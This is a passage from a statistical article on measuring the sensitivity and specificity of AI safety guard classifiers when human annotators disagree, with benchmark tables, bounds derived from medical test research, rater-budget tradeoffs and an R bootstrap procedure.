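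| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose | AegisGuard, Defensive | AegisGuard, Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 67.5 | 74.7 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | – | – |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 77.7 | 70.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 78.5 | 71.5 |

On all five benchmarks with results for both guards, the same setting, stricter or looser, scores higher for both, although the gap on Aegis 2.0 is tiny for AegisGuard. The better setting seems to depend mainly on how strict the benchmark's definition of harm is. On English responses, Qwen3Guard's two modes differ by less than two points on every benchmark except SafeRLHF, where the strict mode leads 70.5 to 64.2. On Chinese responses, the gap reaches about five points on two of the four benchmarks, once in each direction.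 The Qwen Team suggests that policies vary more for prompts than for responses because some benchmarks' policies allow borderline prompts and rely on the model to answer safely, while others aim to block them at the start.

Averages hide these differences. Over Choi and colleagues' six public prompt benchmarks, the Defensive version of AegisGuard averages 75.5 and the Permissive version 75.1, but on the same team's prompts about finance, medicine and law, the Defensive version scores 82.9 and the Permissive version 70.5. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes average 86.2 and 86.3 over the seven English prompt benchmarks in its report. The published average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each benchmark. With either mode fixed in advance, Qwen3Guard would have scored slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older competitor.

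Calibration results also depend on the policy. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the Defensive version of AegisGuard had a calibration error of 30.2% on OpenAI's benchmark, compared with 15.7% for the Permissive version. On HarmBench prompts, which are harmful by design, the Defensive version was better calibrated, with an error of 50.5% compared with 59.4%. A temperature fitted to a public benchmark may partly correct for that benchmark's definition of harm, so operators should fit the temperature to outputs that annotators have labelled under the operator's own policy.

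## When each output has one true label that nobody knows

Suppose a guard model enforces a written policy, and a careful ruling would find each output either harmful or harmless. When annotators split three to two on an output, they have failed to establish which it is. The guard then has a true sensitivity. An evaluator can't calculate it without the missing rulings, but can calculate its lowest and highest possible values.

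### Why the soft range can miss the true score

Beleites and colleagues write that their best-case and worst-case confusion matrices span every performance compatible with the labels and the predictions. This is correct for mixtures, where r = 0.6 means that 60% of a sample belongs to the class, but not when each output has one true label. A flagged output with r = 0.6 is then either a hit, which adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of sensitivity, or a false alarm, which adds 0 to both. All three soft formulas add 0.6 to both.

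With yes-or-no flags, soft sensitivity and soft specificity each have one value instead of a range. In the 100-output example with flags at 0.5, soft sensitivity is 0.87 and soft specificity is 0.94. But if careful rulings found all 20 contested outputs harmless, the true sensitivity would be 1.00 and the true specificity 0.88.

Keeping the graded scores doesn't solve the problem, because with the same rulings, the classifier's average score for "harmless" over the 80 harmless outputs would be 0.80, just below the worst-case soft specificity of 0.81.

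### Deriving the range over possible labels

We can sort the outputs by whether the classifier flagged them and whether the annotators agreed with each other. The numbers are for the 100-output example, where the classifier flags groups A and B.

| | Agreed harmful | Contested | Agreed harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | a = 20 | c = 10 | e = 0 |
| Not flagged | b = 0 | d = 10 | f = 60 |

*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) describes a similar table for medicine. It has nine cells because both the test and the reference can be inconclusive.

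Now suppose that x of the c flagged contested outputs are truly harmful, and y of the d unflagged ones. Then

sensitivity = (a + x) / (a + b + x + y).

Every harmful output among the flagged ones is another hit, so sensitivity rises with x, unless it is already 1. Every harmful output among the unflagged ones is another miss, so sensitivity falls as y grows. It is lowest when x = 0 and y = d, and highest when x = c and y = 0:

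a / (a + b + d) ≤ sensitivity ≤ (a + c) / (a + b + c).

The same reasoning for harmless outputs gives

f / (e + f + c) ≤ specificity ≤ (f + d) / (e + f + d).

In the example, sensitivity lies between 20/30 = 0.67 and 30/30 = 1.00, and specificity between 60/70 = 0.86 and 70/70 = 1.00. Narrowing these ranges requires further assumptions, because a possible set of true labels produces each end. The denominator of the positive predictive value is the number of flags, which doesn't depend on the labels, so the value lies between a / (a + c + e) and (a + c) / (a + c + e), here also 0.67 and 1.00.

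The range for sensitivity can be wide even when only a small proportion of outputs is contested. If we add 900 clearly harmless outputs that the classifier doesn't flag, the contested share falls from 20% to 2%. The range for specificity shrinks to 0.99–1.00, but the range for sensitivity stays at 0.67–1.00, because it depends on how many contested outputs there are compared with agreed harmful ones.

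The closest medical precedent concerns patients who never receive the reference test, so nobody knows whether they have the disease. *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* derives all the pairs of sensitivity and specificity consistent with the observed data, and calls this set the test ignorance region. The values come in pairs because each possible set of labels fixes both measures. In our example, a sensitivity of 0.67 can occur only with a specificity of 0.86, so a report that combined 0.67 with a specificity of 1.00 would describe a result that no set of labels could produce.

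An evaluator can be similarly conservative when a guard fails to return a verdict. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts an indeterminate test result as a false negative if the reference is positive and as a false positive if the reference is negative. If the guard had returned nothing for two outputs in group A, the lower limit of sensitivity would drop from 20/30 to 18/30. Stahlmann and colleagues warn that this rule gives biased estimates of accuracy, so the evaluator should use it only for the lower limit.

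### When one policy decision settles many outputs

The best and worst cases assume that rulings all favor the classifier or all go against it, which rarely happens when people rule on a policy. If the annotators split because the policy doesn't mention lock-picking, one decision about lock-picking gives all those outputs the same label, whether or not the classifier flagged them.

| Ruling on the 20 contested outputs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
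|---|---|---|
| Every label goes against the classifier | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| All harmful (strict policy) | 30/40 = 0.75 | 60/60 = 1.00 |
| All harmless (lenient policy) | 20/20 = 1.00 | 70/80 = 0.88 |
| Every label goes for the classifier | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ten unflagged contested outputs are misses under the strict policy, and the ten flagged ones are false alarms under the lenient policy. An operator who hasn't chosen a policy learns more from the two middle rows than from the extremes.

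These scenarios change the reference labels but not the guard's verdicts, whereas Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes change the verdicts. Comparing scores across public benchmarks is a poor substitute for these scenarios. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, WildGuard has an F1 of 89.4 on Aegis prompts, and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma has 70.3. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation benchmark, ShieldGemma has 82.1 and WildGuard 72.1. The difference in policy probably explains much of this reversal, but the benchmarks also contain different texts.

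FlexBench, a test set by Ding and colleagues, avoids this problem because its severity ratings give the same texts different labels under each policy. The strict policy allows only benign texts, the moderate policy also allows low-severity ones, and the loose policy allows everything up to moderate severity. Even with separate instructions for each policy, GPT-5's F1 was more than 8% lower under its worst policy than under its best.

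Severity levels still leave individual labels uncertain. A language model proposed a category and level for each text, and people then checked and corrected them. Its labels matched the human annotators' on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, which suggests that many texts are hard to place. A thorough evaluator would calculate the range of scores that the possible labels allow within each policy.

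### Moving the vote-share cut-off

Intermediate rules between the strict and lenient policies count an output as harmful if at least one annotator objects, or at least two, and so on. In the 100-output example, sensitivity is 0.75 if the rule requires one or two of the five votes, and 1.00 if it requires three or more. Specificity is 1.00 if the rule requires three votes or fewer, and 0.88 if it requires more. The majority rule, which requires three votes, happens to give the top of the range for both measures.

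The first example has ten separate outputs, A to J, and more varied votes. Its classifier flags A, B, C, E and F.

| Votes needed | Harmful outputs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | A to F | 5/6 = 0.83 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| 2 of 5 | A to E | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 3 of 5 | A to D | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 4 of 5 | A to C | 3/3 = 1.00 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| 5 of 5 | A and B | 2/2 = 1.00 | 5/8 = 0.63 |

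Sensitivity first falls, then jumps once D, the only harmful output that the classifier missed, counts as harmless. It is 0.83 at the strict end and 1.00 at the lenient end but 0.75 under the majority rule, so an evaluator who reported only the two ends would leave out the weakest result. All five rows lie within the range over possible labels, which is 0.67–1.00 for sensitivity and 0.57–1.00 for specificity.

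A vote-share cut-off can represent a policy only if annotators differ solely in how strict they are. If they object to different things, the evaluator needs to relabel the outputs under each candidate policy.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

Sensitivity in the 100-output example is lowest only if all ten outputs in group B, each with three votes for "harmful", are harmless and all ten in group C, each with two such votes, are harmful. This is hard to believe if votes carry any information. The next table shows how much various assumptions narrow the range of possible sensitivities.

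| Assumption about the contested outputs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67–1.00 | 0.86–1.00 |
| Group B contains at least as many harmful outputs as group C | 0.75–1.00 | 0.88–1.00 |
| 40–80% of group B and 20–60% of group C are harmful | 0.80–0.93 | 0.91–0.97 |
| Exactly 60% of group B and 40% of group C are harmful | 0.87 | 0.94 |

In this example, the second row has the same endpoints as the sweep over cut-offs because the extreme cases that satisfy the assumption are the ones where both groups, only group B, or neither group is harmful.

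The soft values are right in the last row, where exactly six outputs in group B and four in group C are harmful, and the classifier catches 26 of 30 harmful outputs. The vote share is now the fraction of a group's outputs that are harmful, so no single output needs to be 60% harmful. The best-case and worst-case formulas also work for groups. If the classifier flagged only five of the ten outputs in group B, and six of the ten were harmful, it would have caught at least one and at most five of the harmful outputs. As shares of the group, these bounds are max(0.6 + 0.5 − 1, 0) = 0.1 and min(0.6, 0.5) = 0.5.

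An evaluator might instead assume that each output's vote share is its probability of being harmful, independently of the other outputs. The true sensitivity would then average about 0.87, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the chance of the lowest value would be roughly 1 in 90 million. But vote shares are often poor estimates of that probability, and the true labels aren't independent if several outputs raise the same policy question. A strict answer to one such question could give a sensitivity of 0.75 without an unlikely coincidence.

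The safest way to narrow the range is to obtain more rulings. Stahlmann and colleagues advise against showing an expert panel the result of the test under evaluation, because the result can sway the panel and make the test look too accurate. They also warn against discrepant analysis, in which researchers use a second reference only for cases where the test and the first reference disagree. Evaluators of guards do the same if they recheck only the apparent errors. In the ten-output example, they would ask experts about D, E and F, and every label that changed would turn an error into a success. Nobody would check the contested outputs where the guard and the majority agree, though both might be wrong. Experts should instead rule on all the contested outputs, or on a random sample of them.

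### When unanimous labels can be wrong too

The range over possible labels depends on every unanimous label being correct. But five annotators can all miss the same coded phrase, and the classifier may miss it too. If two of the 60 outputs in group D were truly harmful, the range for sensitivity would move from 0.67–1.00 to 0.63–0.94.

Medical researchers have long worked with reference tests that make mistakes. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives the narrowest possible bounds on a new test's true sensitivity and specificity. The method requires the reference test's sensitivity and specificity. These must add up to more than 1, because otherwise the reference test is no better than chance. The method assumes nothing about whether the two tests tend to make the same mistakes.

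In one of the paper's examples, scaled to 100 patients, both tests are positive for 45 patients and negative for 45, and each is positive alone for 5. The reference test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, so 50 patients must be sick. The reference test was positive for 45 of them and negative for the other 5, and it was also positive for 5 healthy patients.

In the best case, the new test found the same 45 sick patients as the reference, and the 5 patients for whom only the new test was positive are the sick patients the reference missed. Its sensitivity is then 50/50 = 1.00. In the worst case, it missed 5 of the 45 and the 5 that the reference missed, so its sensitivity is 40/50 = 0.80. Its score against the reference, which Obradović calls "apparent" sensitivity, is 0.90. The new test could therefore be better than the reference, but a study that treats the reference as perfect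 cannot show this.

What we assume about shared mistakes affects the upper end of the range:

| Assumption in Obradović's example | True sensitivity |
|---|---|
| None about shared mistakes | 0.80–1.00 |
| If the reference misses a sick patient, the new test is at least as likely to miss that patient as to find them | 0.80–0.95 |
| The same also holds when the reference calls a healthy patient sick | 0.80–0.90 |
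| The tests' mistakes are independent, given the patient's true condition | 1.00 |

Assuming independence, as Gart and Buck did in 1966, yields a single number. In this case the new test would come out as perfect, so assuming independence for convenience is risky. Later researchers looked for weaker assumptions. In 1981, Thibodeau limited the possible bias by assuming that the tests' results are positively correlated and that the reference is at least as accurate as the new test. In 2018, Emerson and colleagues sketched separate bounds on sensitivity and specificity without assuming independence. Obradović proves how narrow the bounds can be and shows which values of sensitivity and specificity can occur together.

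In a study of a rapid COVID-19 test with 460 participants, the laboratory (PCR) test was positive for 117, and the rapid test found 99 of these, an apparent sensitivity of 0.85. The rapid test was also positive for five people with a negative PCR. Obradović assumes that PCR finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, so 130 participants were infected. The rapid test found between 99 and 104 of them, depending on how many of the five were infected. The correction therefore puts its true sensitivity between 0.76 and 0.80, below the published 0.85.

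A guard trained on crowd labels will probably repeat some of the crowd's mistakes, just as two medical tests may make the same mistakes when they use the same kind of swab. If it does, the top of the range is too optimistic. The full method is harder to apply because the evaluator must know how accurate the annotators are. Obradović admits that checking a reference seems to require another reference, and points to other evidence such as autopsies. No such evidence can settle whether a text violates a policy, but careful expert rulings on a random sample, including outputs on which the annotators all agreed, could give a plausible range for the annotators' accuracy. The method accepts a range instead of exact values, though this makes the bounds wider.

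Estimating that accuracy from the votes alone requires the independence assumption again. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that the usual Dawid–Skene approach cannot determine raters' error rates if their errors may depend on each other. Only bounds are then possible, and they require outside validation data.

Labels from language models raise the same problem. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) takes a simulated diagnostic model of known accuracy and calculates the best and worst scores it could get against such labels. If half the patients are sick, and the model and the labels both have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, the model's apparent sensitivity can range from 0.80 to 1.00. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026), which also takes the accuracy of the reference as known, warns that a test can pass standard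 benchmarks and still leave a doctor less certain than before.

### When more than one answer is correct

Some outputs may have no single true label. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) calls a task indeterminate if some of its items have more than one correct answer. The instructions may be ambiguous, with several possible readings, or vague, which leaves unclear where to draw the line. The paper's example is whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take it as a friendly name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may recognise a slur from the Second World War.

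The researchers count a model's answer as correct if it is in the item's valid response set, which contains every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable reading of the item. In a simulation, scoring against a single label per item underestimated performance by this standard, and the gap grew with the share of indeterminate items.

Finding the valid answers for every item takes a lot of work, so Guerdan and colleagues propose two performance intervals that need less information. The prevalence bound uses only an estimate of how many items are indeterminate. The partition bound also uses a judgement about which items those are, such as the ones where agreement falls below a threshold.

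The ten-output example shows why the second kind of information helps. The classifier matches the majority on seven outputs and differs on D, E and F. Suppose the majority label is always acceptable and two of the ten outputs also allow the other label. If we don't know which two, the classifier's accuracy is between 0.70 and 0.90. If we know they are D and E, the two closest votes, it is exactly 0.90. The partition bound was also much narrower than the prevalence bound in the team's simulation, though real evaluators may misjudge which items are indeterminate.

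This approach is reasonable when the operator has deliberately left a question open, but too generous when the operator's policy answers it. A guard for a Dutch service should probably recognise the slur, and counting either verdict as correct would hide a miss. The measure is also an overall accuracy, which is hard to convert into sensitivity because an output with two valid answers belongs to neither the harmful nor the harmless group. Leaving such outputs out of both groups would again exclude contested cases.

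### Which range answers which question

The last column refers to the 100-output example, with flags at 0.5 unless the table mentions graded scores.

| Question | Measure to report | Sensitivity in the example |
|---|---|---|
| What could the true score be if each contested output has one unknown label? | Range over possible labels | 0.67–1.00 |
| What happens if one policy decision settles all contested outputs? | Strict and lenient scenarios | 0.75 and 1.00 |
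| How does the score depend on the number of objections that make an output harmful? | Sweep over vote-share cut-offs | 0.75 for 1–2 votes, 1.00 for 3–5 |
| What is the score if the vote shares match the true share of harmful outputs in each group? | Expected soft sensitivity | 0.87 |
| How far could graded scores overlap with outputs that are only partly harmful? | Soft range | 0.70–0.90 |
| What could the true score be if unanimous labels may also be wrong? | Obradović's bounds | Requires the annotators' accuracy |
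| How often does the guard give an answer that is correct on some reasonable reading? | Guerdan and colleagues' performance interval | None, as it measures accuracy |

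## How many annotators and outputs are needed

A reported sensitivity can be uncertain for three reasons. People may disagree about an output no matter how many an evaluator asks. If only a few raters judge each output, their vote share is a rough estimate of how all possible raters would vote. And a small test set may, by chance, contain unusually easy or hard cases. The soft range covers only the disagreement, as Beleites and colleagues acknowledge.

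More labels reduce both kinds of sampling error, but an evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between asking more raters about each output and testing more outputs.

### Few raters make the range too narrow

Suppose half of all possible raters would call an output harmful, and the classifier scores it 0.8. As in the tumour example with ten cells, the overlap is 0.30 in the worst case and 0.50 in the best. The evaluator doesn't know what fraction of all raters would call the output harmful, so they estimate it by asking three randomly chosen raters. The probabilities of getting 0, 1, 2 or 3 "harmful" votes are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and the corresponding best-case overlaps are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 0.80. The average best-case overlap is therefore 0.475, which is less than the true 0.50. The next table gives the averages for other numbers of raters.

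| Raters | Worst case | Expected | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.400 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 0.306 | 0.400 | 0.494 |
| Everyone | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.500 |

The expected overlap, r × p, is proportional to r, so vote shares that are too high by chance cancel those that are too low. These errors don't cancel in the best-case overlap, which is the minimum of r and p. If the true share is 0.5 and p is 0.8, a 3–0 vote raises the best-case overlap by only 0.3, to 0.8, while a 0–3 vote lowers it by 0.5. The minimum is concave in r, so the best-case estimate is never higher on average than the true value. The worst-case formula is convex, so its estimate is never lower on average than the true value. With a single rater, r is always 0 or 1, so the best-case and worst-case overlaps are equal.

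One rater per output is therefore enough for the expected sensitivity, provided that the evaluator draws raters at random from the relevant pool and the test set is large. (Sensitivity is a ratio of two sums. Each sum is right on average, but their ratio is only approximately right in a small test set.)

In the 100-output example, let the vote shares of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 be the shares in the whole pool, and let fresh raters judge each output. For a large test set with the same mix of outputs, the average sensitivities are:

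| Raters per output | Worst case | Expected | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 3 | 0.713 | 0.780 | 0.857 |
| 5 | 0.707 | 0.780 | 0.867 |
| 10 | 0.701 | 0.780 | 0.885 |
| 20 | 0.700 | 0.780 | 0.893 |
| Everyone | 0.700 | 0.780 | 0.900 |

The best case needs more raters than the worst case because the guard's scores for the contested outputs are close to the true shares (a score of 0.7 for a share of 0.6, and 0.3 for 0.4). The minimum switches from r to p where the two are equal, so small errors in r matter most there. The effect would be even larger for a guard whose scores equalled the true shares. Its best-case sensitivity should be 1.00, but it would average 0.94 with five raters per output.

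By contrast, having few raters makes the ceiling for the expected value too high on average. Its numerator is the sum of r², and random error in r increases the average square. With five raters, the ceiling in the example averages 0.87 instead of 0.84, and with one rater it is always 1.00. To correct this, if k of K raters say "harmful", the evaluator can replace r² with k(k − 1) / (K(K − 1)), the chance that two different raters of that output, picked at random, both say "harmful". This estimate is correct on average with as few as two raters per output.

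*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) averages min(r, 1 − r) across items to estimate the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. For a single output, min(r, 1 − r) is also the widest soft range its label allows. The paper proves that the estimate from m votes per item is never too high on average. It is too low by at most order 1/m for items with a clear majority, but this bound loosens to order 1/√m near an even split. With five raters, the average min(r, 1 − r) is 0.098 instead of 0.1 for an output with a true share of 0.9, and 0.298 instead of 0.4 for one with a true share of 0.6. Most of the error therefore comes from closely split outputs, which also produce most of the range.

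An evaluator can check for this problem by recalculating the range on random subsets of the votes. In the example, the range widens from 0.144 with three raters to 0.160 with five, a sign that it has not yet reached its true width of 0.200. The Beta-Binomial estimate does not fix the problem, because it also moves the labels of clear outputs away from 0 and 1.

### How many outputs

For yes-or-no labels and flags, the standard error of sensitivity is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the sensitivity and n counts only the harmful outputs. To measure a sensitivity of 0.90 to within 0.05 either way, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 140 harmful outputs. If 2.7% of the material is harmful, as in the random Bluesky posts, finding that many requires labelling a random sample of roughly 5,100. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many outputs. Red-teaming can supply harmful outputs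 more cheaply, but the result then describes sensitivity to red-teaming attacks.

Outputs that share a prompt are also worth less than independent ones, because a guard that misses one answer to a prompt will often miss the others. The usual correction divides the number of outputs by a design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between results for the same prompt. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which examines how chatbots yield to false medical claims, applies this formula to a check of an automated judge against human raters. The check used 480 items based on only ten medical questions. With 48 items per question and an assumed correlation of just 0.05, the design effect is 3.35, so the 480 items carry about as much information as 143 independent ones.

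### A resampling procedure

Bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing from the data with replacement, can combine both kinds of sampling error with the soft range. It needs at least two votes per output, and preferably many more.

1. Calculate the worst-case, expected and best-case sensitivities from the original votes.
2. Draw as many outputs as the test set contains, with replacement. Some will appear several times and others not at all. If several outputs share a prompt, draw whole prompts instead.
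3. For each drawn output, draw as many votes as it has, again with replacement, and calculate a new r. Leave the classifier's score p unchanged.
4. Recalculate all three sensitivities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 2,000 times.
6. Report the lower confidence limit of the worst case and the upper confidence limit of the best case, alongside the original three values.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two-stage draw to compare models. In its simulations, this method detected a real difference with less data than standard tests that first average each item's ratings.

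Using the 2.5th percentile of the resampled worst cases and the 97.5th percentile of the resampled best cases as limits can make the interval too narrow. Redrawing the votes adds a second round of rater noise, which narrows the range again. Suppose the 100-output example has five votes per output, split exactly as in the original table. The observed best case is 0.90, but the resampled values average only 0.87. Their 97.5th percentile is roughly 0.90, so the interval would leave no room for error above the observed value.

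Reflecting the percentiles around the observed value largely corrects this shift. The upper limit is then twice the observed best case minus the 2.5th percentile, which gives between 0.97 and 0.98. The lower limit is twice the observed worst case minus the 97.5th percentile, or about 0.61. Including sampling error therefore widens the range from 0.70–0.90 to about 0.61–0.98. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar reflection, but around the average of the resampled values, which would not correct the shift.

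In R, with one row of 0s and 1s per output in `votes` and the scores in `p`, the procedure is:

```r
sens3 <- function(r, p) c(
  worst    = sum(pmax(r + p - 1, 0)),
  expected = sum(r * p),
  best     = sum(pmin(r, p))) / sum(r)

obs  <- sens3(rowMeans(votes), p)
reps <- replicate(2000, {
  i <- sample(nrow(votes), replace = TRUE)
  r <- apply(votes[i, ], 1, function(v) mean(sample(v, replace = TRUE)))
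  sens3(r, p[i])
})

2 * obs["worst"] - quantile(reps["worst", ], 0.975)  # lower limit
2 * obs["best"]  - quantile(reps["best", ], 0.025)   # upper limit
```

A reflected limit can fall outside 0–1, in which case the evaluator should cut it off there.

### When the same few raters label everything

So far, we have assumed that each output has its own randomly chosen raters. In practice, a team of three or five people often labels the whole test set, so their personal habits affect the labels on every output. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) models a rating as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the dialogue, an effect of the rater and random noise. Averaging over k raters divides the variance of the rater effect by k. If the same k people rate everything, adding dialogues does not reduce that variance.

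Using the same raters for every output can add a large error. Suppose that in the 100-output example 40% of possible raters object to groups B and C, 20% object only to B, and 40% object to neither, so the vote shares for B and C are still 0.6 and 0.4. An evaluator who hires one person to label everything will find an expected sensitivity of 0.70, 0.83 or 0.90, depending on the person's type, and never the true 0.78. If five people label everything, the choice of raters gives the result a standard deviation of about 0.04, compared with 0.01 if each output gets five new raters. A test set a hundred times larger would cut the 0.01 to 0.001 but leave the 0.04 unchanged.

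The resampling must follow how the evaluator collected the labels. If every rater labelled every output, the evaluator instead draws one set of raters in each repetition of step 3 and uses their votes for all the outputs. If separate teams labelled separate batches, the evaluator draws batches first, and then outputs and raters within each batch. A team of five gives only 126 different sets to draw, so the limits will be crude. The evaluator can then recruit more people or state that the result applies to this team's judgement. The second choice is reasonable if the team consists of the experts who interpret the operator's policy.

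Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how ignoring shared raters affects significance tests. They simulated two models by resampling real ratings, replaced 30% of one model's responses with random ones, and tested whether the difference was statistically significant. On the DICES conversations, comparing accuracy with 5,000 labels gave a p-value of 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when they drew the same raters for all conversations. On social-media comments labelled in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of labels needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

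### More outputs or more raters

The 100-output example shows the tradeoffs between different ways of dividing 500 labels. Both columns assume the same mix of outputs and a new random sample of raters for each output.

| Division of 500 labels | Standard deviation of expected sensitivity | Average soft range (true width 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 outputs, 1 rater each | 0.017 | 0 |
| 100 outputs, 5 raters each | 0.030 | 0.16 |
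| 50 outputs, 10 raters each | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| 25 outputs, 20 raters each | 0.056 | 0.19 |

For the expected value, it is best to spend everything on outputs. For the range, the evaluator needs many raters.

Dorner and Hardt prove in *Don't Label Twice* (2024) that, to find out which of two binary classifiers is more accurate, an evaluator should collect one label each for more items rather than majority votes on fewer. Similarly, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that collecting one human rating per document gave more stable rankings than collecting two ratings each for half as many documents.

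Having many raters per item helps when the measure compares whole vote shares. Pandita, Korn and colleagues fitted simulated raters to existing datasets and compared a model that answers exactly like the raters with one whose answers contain 30% noise. They tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 labels, with 1 to 500 raters per item. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant difference, and the number of raters per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between two sets of vote shares. With two classes, it is twice |p − r|, so it resembles the error in Sens_MAE.

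| Dataset | Accuracy against the majority | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social-media comments) | 2,500 labels, 1 rater | 1,000 labels, 120 raters |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 labels, 1 rater | 500 labels, 80 raters |
| D3code (offensive language) | 2,500 labels, 2 raters | 1,000 labels, 140 raters |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for practitioners, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion, and say that about 1,000 labels can be enough. A guard evaluator should not copy these designs directly. With 120 raters per item, 1,000 labels allow only eight items, too few to cover the kinds of harm in a typical policy. Eight items can be enough in the simulation because it adds noise to every item, but a real guard may fail only on certain topics. The simulated models also give as many answers per item as there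 are raters, so adding raters also adds samples of the model's behaviour. A guard that returns one fixed score does not benefit from those extra samples. The team acknowledges that its simulator does not cover models with soft outputs.

The 1,000-label figure also depends on how large a difference the evaluator wants to detect. In the later study by Pandita, Welty and colleagues, reducing the noise from 30% to 20% raised the number of labels needed to compare accuracy on DICES from 5,000 to 25,000, even with raters drawn separately for each conversation. Homan, Korn and colleagues built small differences into simulated data based partly on tweets collected by Leonardelli's team. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item to detect a difference in mean absolute error. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the raters, adding items helped more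 than adding raters.

An evaluator who wants both the expected value and the range can split the budget. One vote on each of several thousand outputs gives a precise expected sensitivity, and about 20 votes on each of a few hundred of them give a usable range and ceiling. The evaluator should choose the few hundred at random, because picking only outputs on which two early votes differed would exaggerate the disagreement and miss contested outputs on which those two raters agreed.

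### Rankings that change with the annotators

Changing the annotators can also change which system ranks first. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeatedly drawing random subsets of a dataset's annotators and ranking the systems again. It compared majority voting and Dawid–Skene with its own method, also called STABLEVAL. Like Dawid–Skene, the method estimates each annotator's typical errors, but it keeps the resulting probabilities instead of converting each one to a single label. A response that is probably correct earns partial credit, and a system's score is the average credit of its responses.

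The team used four datasets with human judgements. The table gives the standard deviation of each system's rank across subsets, averaged over the systems.

| Dataset | Systems | Annotators | Unanimous responses | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 65 | 16.6% | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in conversations) | 2 | 8 | 78.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
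| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 169 | 65.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 69.2% | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

On MT-Bench, where annotators disagreed most, STABLEVAL reduced the variation by about a quarter compared with majority voting. All three methods ranked the systems in the same order when they used every annotator. The two best systems had majority-vote scores of 0.791 and 0.781, so a few changed labels could easily swap their ranks. The zeros for ConvAbuse and QAGS are weak evidence of stability in general, because each dataset has only two systems, with scores far apart. On MSLR, which had two annotators and 39 responses, STABLEVAL was the least stable method. The team says STABLEVAL needs enough labels to estimate each annotator's reliability.

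Bonagiri and colleagues also argue that majority voting must be unstable whenever a single vote decides an item's label. This holds only if the systems' scores are close, a condition they include in their proof sketch but not in the formal statement. Annotator quality alone is not enough to change a ranking either. On ConvAbuse, the estimated accuracy of the eight annotators ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, yet the ranking never changed.

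A stable ranking can also be wrong, since a method that ignored the annotators would be perfectly stable. In simulations with known true scores, Dawid–Skene had the smallest errors in nearly every setting. The paper says that STABLEVAL consistently had smaller errors than majority voting, but in its results for three labels per item, STABLEVAL had the larger mean squared error (0.0057 versus 0.0048). Safety datasets commonly have three labels per item. An evaluator with so few can still use the paper's test of leaving out one annotator at a time and checking whether the preferred guard stays the same.

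## Scoring refusal classifiers when a response refuses only in part

Adding annotators does not remove every partial label, because some responses refuse only in part. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the history of the pin tumbler lock and for instructions on picking one, and the chatbot gives the history but declines to give the instructions. Annotators can agree completely about this response and still label it a partial refusal. The response is a real mixture, like tissue that contains some tumour cells, so the soft measures should fit it better than they fit a split vote.

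### How datasets label partial refusals

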